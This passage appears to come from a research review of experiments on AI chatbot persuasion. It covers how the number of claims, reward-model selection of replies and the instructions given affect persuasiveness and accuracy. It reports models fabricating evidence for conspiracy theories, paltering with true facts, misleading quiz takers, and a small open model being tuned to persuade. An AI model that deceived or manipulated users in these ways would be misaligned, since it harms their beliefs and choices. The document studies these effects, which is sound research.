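The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models to an average of 92 seconds per reply and shortened their messages to human length.

The models did not keep to a word limit reliably, so the researchers corrected the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned sample already collected, the next target is

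(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 57 over the first half of the sample, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a plausible range of 1.7 points either way). Without them, it was 4.2 points more persuasive. People who talked to the limited version rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 12 points out of 100. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by roughly half as much.

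The researchers think the number of claims explains the difference. An automated fact-checking system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the ordinary AI and about 12 from the limited one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and humans.

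This evidence is weaker than the result for speed and length, because the limits changed several things at once and nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The debaters' figures suggest that something besides the number of claims also matters. Coaching raised their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.5. They matched the limited AI with fewer than half as many claims.

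Listeners were poor judges of whether the claims were true. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but listeners would have had difficulty telling which kind they were reading.

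### From opinions to actions

Some experiments have measured what people do as well as what they say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

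Chatbots that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, neither reliably different from zero. Instructing the model to give information about the issue had the largest effect on opinions but the smallest on signing (16.2 points). Letting it mix every technique, including appeals to emotion and concrete plans for acting, increased signing by 23.7 points. However, all the strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, and with only eight strategies, a modest correlation would be easy to miss.

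Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. The chatbot was mobilising these supporters more than convincing them. Lin and colleagues had found a similar division in the US election, where chatbots changed opponents' preferences and made supporters say they were more likely to vote.

A persuader that changes more opinions therefore won't necessarily get more people to act. The fourth experiment against human experts tested this with donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

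Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so it still used information, but about the effect of acting rather than the merits of a policy. The amounts were small, and the researchers caution that larger or recurring donations might be harder to get.

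### How long the effects last, and whether they are real

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 of them responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

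A common objection to all these experiments is that the participants were paid volunteers. A referee of Lin and colleagues' study argued that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that they would be more distracted and cynical in a real campaign. The researchers mostly concede the point about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues write that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and Rand says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar.

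This objection is weaker for the comparison with humans, because the same kind of volunteers talked to both the AI and the human persuaders. The AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and it appeared in people's first session, before they had any practice as participants. These results don't establish how people who would never volunteer would respond.

Participants may also have reported a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one. The signatures and donations count against this, since people gave up some privacy or money, although a participant eager to please might also donate a few pence. Hackenburg and colleagues point to the follow-up instead. Someone who had only been polite would have little reason to still report a changed view ten months later, so the remaining 1.9 points are probably real. The follow-up cannot show how much of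 the other 11 points was real persuasion that wore off.

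## What makes a model more persuasive, and what happens to its accuracy?

The AI packed its arguments against the debaters with information, a strategy that came from an earlier and larger project. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 positions in British politics, in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener, and then checked whether the chatbots' claims were true.

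The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, bringing the total number of participants to 76,977. Each participant rated a position from 0 to 100, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for the position without revealing that aim. People could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group talked to a chatbot about something harmless, such as cats or office work.

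Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points with a message and 8.8 with a conversation, while GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 and 10.5. A month later, 3.0 points of the effect remained for GPT-4o's message and 3.2 for its conversations. Most of conversation's advantage therefore seems to have worn off, though the estimate for the message is imprecise (plausible range 1.5 to 4.5).

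### Model size

The researchers measured a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations in the first stage of its training. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in this number was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion (plausible range 1.07 to 2.13).

That figure mixes scale with post-training, which every company does differently. To separate the two, the researchers gave the same conversational training to ten open models, which anyone can download and modify. Among these, a tenfold increase in computation corresponded to a gain of 1.83 points. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) took about 50 times as much computation to train as the version with 8 billion. Fifty is 10 to the power 1.7, so the expected gap is 1.7 × 1.83 = 3.1 points. The measured gap was 3.5 points.

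Among the companies' own chatbots, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.0), both of which are considerably larger by outside estimates. It also moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference likely comes from a change in OpenAI's post-training, the details of which are not public. On the study's fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

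### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train for persuasion directly. In one method, they picked out about 9,000 conversations that had moved people more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict, and trained the Llama models to imitate them. This added 0.26 points, which may be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's possible replies. It worked as follows:

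1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they had each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after one turn, after two turns and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each fragment, how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.
3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies to every message.
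4. The reward model scored all the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

Suppose a participant objects that net zero will raise energy bills. The chatbot drafts three replies, which are a point about the falling price of wind power, a story about a family with a heat pump, and a question about which bills the participant means. If the reward model predicts shifts of 9, 6 and 4 points, the participant gets the reply about wind power. The reward model only selects among the chatbot's replies and does not train it. It also does not check whether the quoted price is correct.

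The Llama models had a persuasive effect of 7.3 points without the reward model, which added another 2.3 points. For the companies' chatbots, it added an average of only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these chatbots' candidate replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from. All the candidates for a given conversation in these experiments also followed the same strategy, and the researchers expect that a reward model could do better if it chose among replies with different strategies.

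### Instructions and personal data

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could. Each of the others added a strategy from research on human persuasion.

| Strategy | Effect relative to the simple instruction (pp) |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.4 |
| Argue like a parliamentary debater | +1.3 |
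| Show that other people agree | 0.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.8 |
| Listen at length before arguing ("deep canvassing") | −1.5 |

The information instruction moved opinions by 10.60 points and the simple one by 8.34. Deep canvassing's place at the bottom of the table is more surprising, because it has worked well for human campaigners. It may work less well for a chatbot if people doubt that a machine is listening, so the ranking applies to these strategies when language models use them.

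Personal data made much less difference. In the first experiment, half the chatbots received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers added nine facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI, and used them in training and in the reward model. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point.

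Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that mostly the same arguments work on everyone. But the chatbots without personal data could still respond to what participants wrote, so the experiment measured only how much personal data adds to a chatbot that can already adapt during the conversation. It also didn't test a chatbot with months of past conversations with its user.

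### What each claim adds

The information instruction also produced the highest claim density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (plausible range 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, a conversation with 25 claims would move opinions 5.8 points more than the average conversation, which had 5.6 claims.

Each further claim probably adds less once a conversation already has many. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 27.8 claims per conversation under the information instruction and 9.4 under the others. The extra 18.4 claims should have added 5.5 points, but they added 3.5. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length in their contest with debaters, it made about 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 points rather than the expected 7.5.

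It is also uncertain whether the claims themselves persuade people. As in the contest with debaters, nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The information instruction also told the chatbot to cite studies, address misconceptions and build a logical case, any of which might persuade people. A long list of facts might also make a chatbot seem expert, whatever the facts are. With only eight strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion (0.77) could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. A better test would keep the argument the same and add or remove claims at random.

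Other results from the same experiments do support the link between claim density and persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation and became much more persuasive, while the companies' chatbots in the third experiment made only about 0.3 more and became slightly more persuasive. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the AI's count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. Across every combination of model, training and instruction, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

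Newer chatbots may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion instruction and 60 of the positions from these experiments. It counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original data. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the change because the original average includes weak models and strategies that discouraged facts.

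### How accurate the claims were

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the chatbots' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers judged 198 of the messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their average ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84. The AI's ratings of other models' messages were not checked against human ratings.

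By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. The smallest model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, was the least accurate, at 40%. Among the companies' chatbots, though, newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, about 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

The information instruction made all four chatbots in the third experiment less accurate. Each cell below gives the average under the other seven instructions, followed by the figure under the information instruction.

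| Chatbot | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

More than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate when it was instructed to rely on facts. It made the most claims of the four models but was not the most persuasive, another sign that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness.

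A model's accuracy rate can fall even as it makes more true claims. The figures imply that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation under the other instructions, and 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate ones under the information instruction. That is more than twice as many true claims and about five times as many false ones.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction. The same August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 80% in the second experiment and 89% in the third, only weeks apart. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

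Accuracy did not fall with every change that increased persuasion.

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model on the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly zero | +4.9 |
| Ten times the computation, same conversational training | +1.8 | +5.0 |

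Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appeared when the researchers or a company changed how a model of a given size used what it had learned.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used machine learning to select the 500 conversations with the highest expected effect. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, they moved opinions by 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

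### Why accuracy fell

Falsehoods might be more convincing than truths, since a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. If so, a reward model trained on changes of opinion would select for falsehoods, and these would be strategic lies in the functional sense, even though nobody had asked the model to lie.

The data give this explanation little support. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also estimated the effect of inaccurate claims across all the combinations of model, training and instruction, holding the total number of claims constant. More inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion in any of the four sets of conversations.

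In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more (0.31 for a claim of any kind, minus 0.30 for its being inaccurate). These estimates compare whole groups of conversations, so they do not prove that listeners saw through the false claims. A chatbot such as Grok-3 may be less persuasive for reasons unrelated to its errors.

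Another possibility is that the chatbots ran out of true things to say. A model may have learned only a handful of facts about a policy well, so when it has to produce 25 claims, it turns to material it has learned less well. Among the four chatbots in the third experiment, accuracy fell more in those where the information instruction added more claims, which fits this explanation. The instruction also asked for specific studies and for facts the listener was unlikely to have heard, and language models easily get such obscure details wrong. But four chatbots is a small sample, and imitation training made claims more accurate while slightly increasing their number. A more direct test would be whether accuracy declines during a conversation, which the researchers did not report.

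Being told to persuade might also make a model less careful, so that it states things it would have qualified or left out in a neutral answer. This cannot by itself explain the effect of the information instruction, because all eight instructions told the chatbot to persuade, but it could explain some of the errors that occurred under every instruction. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models for the same number of facts without giving them a side to argue, which these experiments did not do.

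Most of the false claims seem to be a by-product of producing many claims. That puts them closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to lies, since the training and instructions favoured convincing claims whether or not they were true. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable, since some models in the later contest were more accurate than the human persuaders even with the information instruction.

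### What a small open model can do

With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0. This made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6), a leading commercial chatbot at the time. A model of this size can run on a good laptop. Its users can remove the developer's safeguards, and no company sees their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots, for example to promote extremist ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country.

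However, the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained and ran on its own servers, and it had to score 12 candidates for every message. An imitator would need another capable model to do this, as well as data on what changes people's minds. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed in 2021, that would cost roughly $170,000, which is too much for most individuals but well within the budget of a political party or a government.

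Very small models are much less useful to a propagandist. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model moved opinions by only 1.2 points, which may be due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was far more persuasive. Even without the reward model, about 29% of its claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, nearly the same share as GPT-4.5's.

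## Do falsehoods persuade as well as the truth?

When chatbots filled political arguments with factual claims, the false ones seemed to add little to their persuasiveness. But those chatbots argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they could find true claims to support either side. A strategic liar often has to defend a false conclusion, which most of the real evidence contradicts.

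One hypothesis is that the truth should be more persuasive, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and strong arguments move people more than weak ones do. The opposing hypothesis is that liars have the advantage because they do not need real evidence. A chatbot can invent a study that answers the listener's exact doubt, and few people check a claim during a conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes the possible result as "supernormal arguments", which satisfy people's sense of what is plausible without staying close to the truth. The review also suggests testing whether an AI can persuade people of either side of the same issue. If it shifts their views equally in both directions, its persuasiveness cannot depend much on which side is true.

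### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, at random. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

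In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The 1.5-point difference may be due to chance (the plausible range runs from 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion). In the second experiment, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o. Its safeguards hardly mattered, as it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points after promotion and fell by 12.9 points after debunking.

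The experiments had no control group, so these figures measure changes from each person's initial belief. Earlier studies using the same method found almost no change after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Still, if simply rating a theory twice raised everyone's belief by a point, the measured increases in belief would be too large and the decreases too small, so the comparison could miss a small advantage for either side.

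One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government was using "chemtrails", chemicals that aircraft supposedly release, to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and supported it with fabricated evidence. The participant's replies went from tentative worry to calls for people to stand up to those in power, and the rating rose to 99. The researchers then disclosed that the AI might have used false information. In a second conversation, a fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the transcript of the first, rebutted the false claims. It explained, for example, that the trails people often see in the sky are contrails, which form when water vapour from the engines freezes. The participant's final rating was 10.

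In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for their theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16% of those who heard the case against moved at least 40 points away. So although the average shifts were similar, promotion mostly made people somewhat more open to a theory, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment. This may be because one decisive fact can refute a theory, whereas suggestive evidence can only make it more likely.

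### Corrections and ratings of the chatbot

In the first experiment, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points from its level after the promoting conversation, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. But the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from an AI that had access to every false claim, and people had just confirmed in writing that they had probably heard falsehoods. The researchers last measured belief straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether the correction lasted. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get a correction.

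Before the correction, people in the first experiment thought well of the chatbot that misled them. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more in the misled group. The most likely reason is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them and the debunking one contradicted them.

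The paper is inconsistent about which chatbot received better ratings. Its abstract says that the promoting chatbot generally did, and the separate results of the first two experiments agree. But a paragraph that pools all four experiments reports the opposite, with ratings 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking and trust 0.09 higher. The fourth experiment may have differed from the others, or the paragraph may have its labels switched. A labelling error seems more likely, since the first two experiments each found the same 0.09 gap in trust in favour of promotion.

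### Restricting the chatbot to true claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They then compared the claims from all three experiments, counting a claim as false if an AI fact-checker with web search rated it below 40 out of 100.

| GPT-4o version | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, debunking |
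|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary, true claims only | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction barely weakened the debunking chatbot but cut the promoting chatbot's effect by more than half, for two reasons. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. In the other 85%, the model promoted the theory, but with only 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence. By these figures, the two reasons contributed similar amounts to the drop.

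The comparison between the second and third experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the researchers recruited the samples separately. Participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But age had no clear relation to how much people's views shifted, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Within the third experiment, which randomly assigned people to hear one side or the other, truth had a clear advantage of more than 6 points.

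Even so, a chatbot limited almost entirely to true claims still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It had to palter, or mislead with true statements. In the chemtrail case, for example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, that the CIA once ran secret mind-control experiments, and that some aircraft trails last for hours. If it doesn't mention the ordinary explanation for the trails or that these facts are unconnected, the listener may draw the false conclusion. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and a fact-checker who checked only the individual claims would find nothing to correct.

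Selection is only one way to distort true evidence. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models with a goal do this, draws on studies of human communication showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them.

Lies seem to add little to such methods. Even the chatbots that could invent evidence mostly made accurate claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not far below the overall averages. However, accuracy was not randomly assigned within the experiments, so the theories in those conversations may have been easier to defend with real facts.

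### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Three of the four models mostly complied when instructed to promote conspiracy theories.

| Model | Tried to promote | False claims when promoting | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, debunking |
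|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Averaged over these models, promotion moved belief by 20.1 points and debunking by 20.3. The effects were larger than GPT-4o's, but truth again had no advantage. Claude moved people furthest towards the theories while making the smallest share of false claims, and Gemini moved them least while making the largest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also declined more often, but the results give no sign that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

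GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for their theory, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. When instructed to debunk, it was far more successful at moving people in the intended direction. Companies can therefore train their models in ways that give truth an advantage over falsehood, but in early 2026 most had not.

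Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Trust made them easier to inform and to mislead, and it didn't help them tell which was happening. Frequent AI users moved less. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### What people would post

The fourth experiment also tested what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Five AI models then rated whether each post argued for or against the theory.

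After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and about 4 after Gemini, and chance could explain each of these increases. When the models did as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. (The paper also gives a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but most of that comes from GPT-5.2 arguing the other way.)

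Promotion and debunking changed private belief by similar amounts, so belief cannot explain why debunking changed posts more. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. A person who now thinks a theory is 70% likely may still not want to endorse it publicly. In line with this, debunking changed posts more than promotion did even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side.

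This caution could slow the spread of a chatbot's lies from one person to another, but how much it would do so outside a survey is less certain. People have less of a reputation to protect when they post anonymously or in a group where the theory is popular. A belief that people keep to themselves can still affect how they vote or whether they vaccinate their children.

### Right and wrong quiz answers

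Conspiracy theories are unusual falsehoods because they come with ready-made arguments. Liu and colleagues used quiz questions instead. In their study, 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, optical illusions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

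People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this gap comes from what people already knew. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so an honest persuader started with about 70% of people on its side and a dishonest one with about 30%. Compared with working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones, so by this measure the lies had a slightly larger effect.

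However, there were also more people to mislead than to correct. About 30 in every 100 would have answered wrongly on their own, and honest persuasion corrected roughly 12 of them (41%). About 70 would have answered correctly, and dishonest persuasion misled roughly 15 of them (22%). The human persuaders changed accuracy by only 7.8 points in each direction, which means they corrected 26% of the first group and misled 11% of the second. So people with the wrong answer were about twice as likely to change it as people with the right one. This may be because true arguments are better, or because people who are wrong are more often guessing and hold their answers less firmly.

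Claude's lies also became less effective as the quiz went on. Compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly fall. After people confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they were less likely to follow its later ones, true or false. In a follow-up, lies by DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, also became less effective over the quiz, but those by human persuaders did not.

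### Invented statistics and deceptive explanations

Instructing an AI to use statistics, and to invent them where necessary, did little on its own to make it more persuasive in *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a study in which 33 people debated topics such as space tourism with GPT-4o-mini. When told to use statistics and make them up where real ones did not exist, the model moved 43.5% of people towards its side, compared with 42.7% without that instruction. A version in which several AI agents planned the reply together and fitted the statistics to the listener's background and personality moved 51%. A short text by a human author moved 32%.

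Each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 17 points, so even the largest gap may be due to chance. The design also cannot separate the effect of invented statistics from that of real ones, because the model was free to use both. The researchers noticed that the statistics often had nothing to do with what the listener cared about, which may explain why they did not help by themselves. For example, when one participant argued that companies should have to report their effects on the climate, the model replied with figures on how much the reporting would cost the companies.

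Explanations can also make a falsehood convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

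A false verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this was because the deceptive explanations were more novel. A simpler explanation is that people may have already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations mostly confirmed their views and left little to change, while deceptive ones contradicted them.

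People did resist explanations whose reasons didn't support the conclusion. Suppose an AI says that a headline about a television channel's expansion is true because the channel once hired a politician's campaign manager. A reader can see that the reason is irrelevant and doesn't need to look anything up. An invented fact that would support the conclusion if it were true is harder to reject, because the reader has to know or find out that it is false.

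An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), covered 1,192 people, about half of whom rated trivia instead of headlines. It is less reliable. Its examples label the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

### When truth has an advantage

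The listener's prior knowledge seems to matter most. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They asked people 30 questions about physics, probability and logic that were so hard that students did no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

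In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against each participant's answer to a question they had been especially unsure about. It won people over to the right answer 76% of the time and to the wrong answer 82% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Truth did better when people were very confident. Across the first two experiments, the model talked people out of confident wrong answers 84% of the time and out of confident right answers 57% of the time. People who are confident and right often know enough to spot a flaw in the argument against their answer, while people who are unsure have less knowledge to test an argument with.

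Another experiment compared conversations with hints that only named an answer. When participants did not find out afterwards whether they had been right, a conversation persuaded 81% of them if the AI argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. Hints persuaded 25% when they were true and 32% when they were false. This suggests that truth is more persuasive than falsehood when the persuader has to give reasons and answer questions. However, the assistant that argued for true answers had also been right on every earlier question, which may have contributed to the difference.

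Arguing for the truth helped human advisors more than it helped GPT-5. In the last experiment, which again used questions people felt confident about, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The smaller gap for AI may be due to chance, but if it is real, replacing human persuaders with AI would help liars more than honest advocates.

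Feedback can restore some of truth's advantage. Jones and colleagues had one assistant argue for the wrong answer four times in a row, then try to talk people out of a correct answer that they were about 95% sure of. It succeeded with 21% of those who had learned the right answer after each conversation, and with 48% of those who had not. Even people who got feedback could not tell why an assistant kept being wrong. In the first experiment, they considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became warier of the AI's false arguments over time, perhaps because they knew enough of the answers to notice its errors.

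Hearing a second AI argue the other side can also help people tell true claims from false ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared two ways of advising people about COVID-19 claims. In one, a single AI advisor argued for the right answer half the time. In the other, two AIs argued opposite sides. People judged the claims more accurately after the debate, and those who already held mainstream beliefs improved most, by 15.2%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate helps people correct their judgments.

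A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has none of this help. They hear one side, know too little to object and may never learn whether the answer was right. The experiments show no reliable advantage for truth in that situation unless the model's training or instructions provide one.

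## Can owners, advertisers or training make a chatbot mislead its users?

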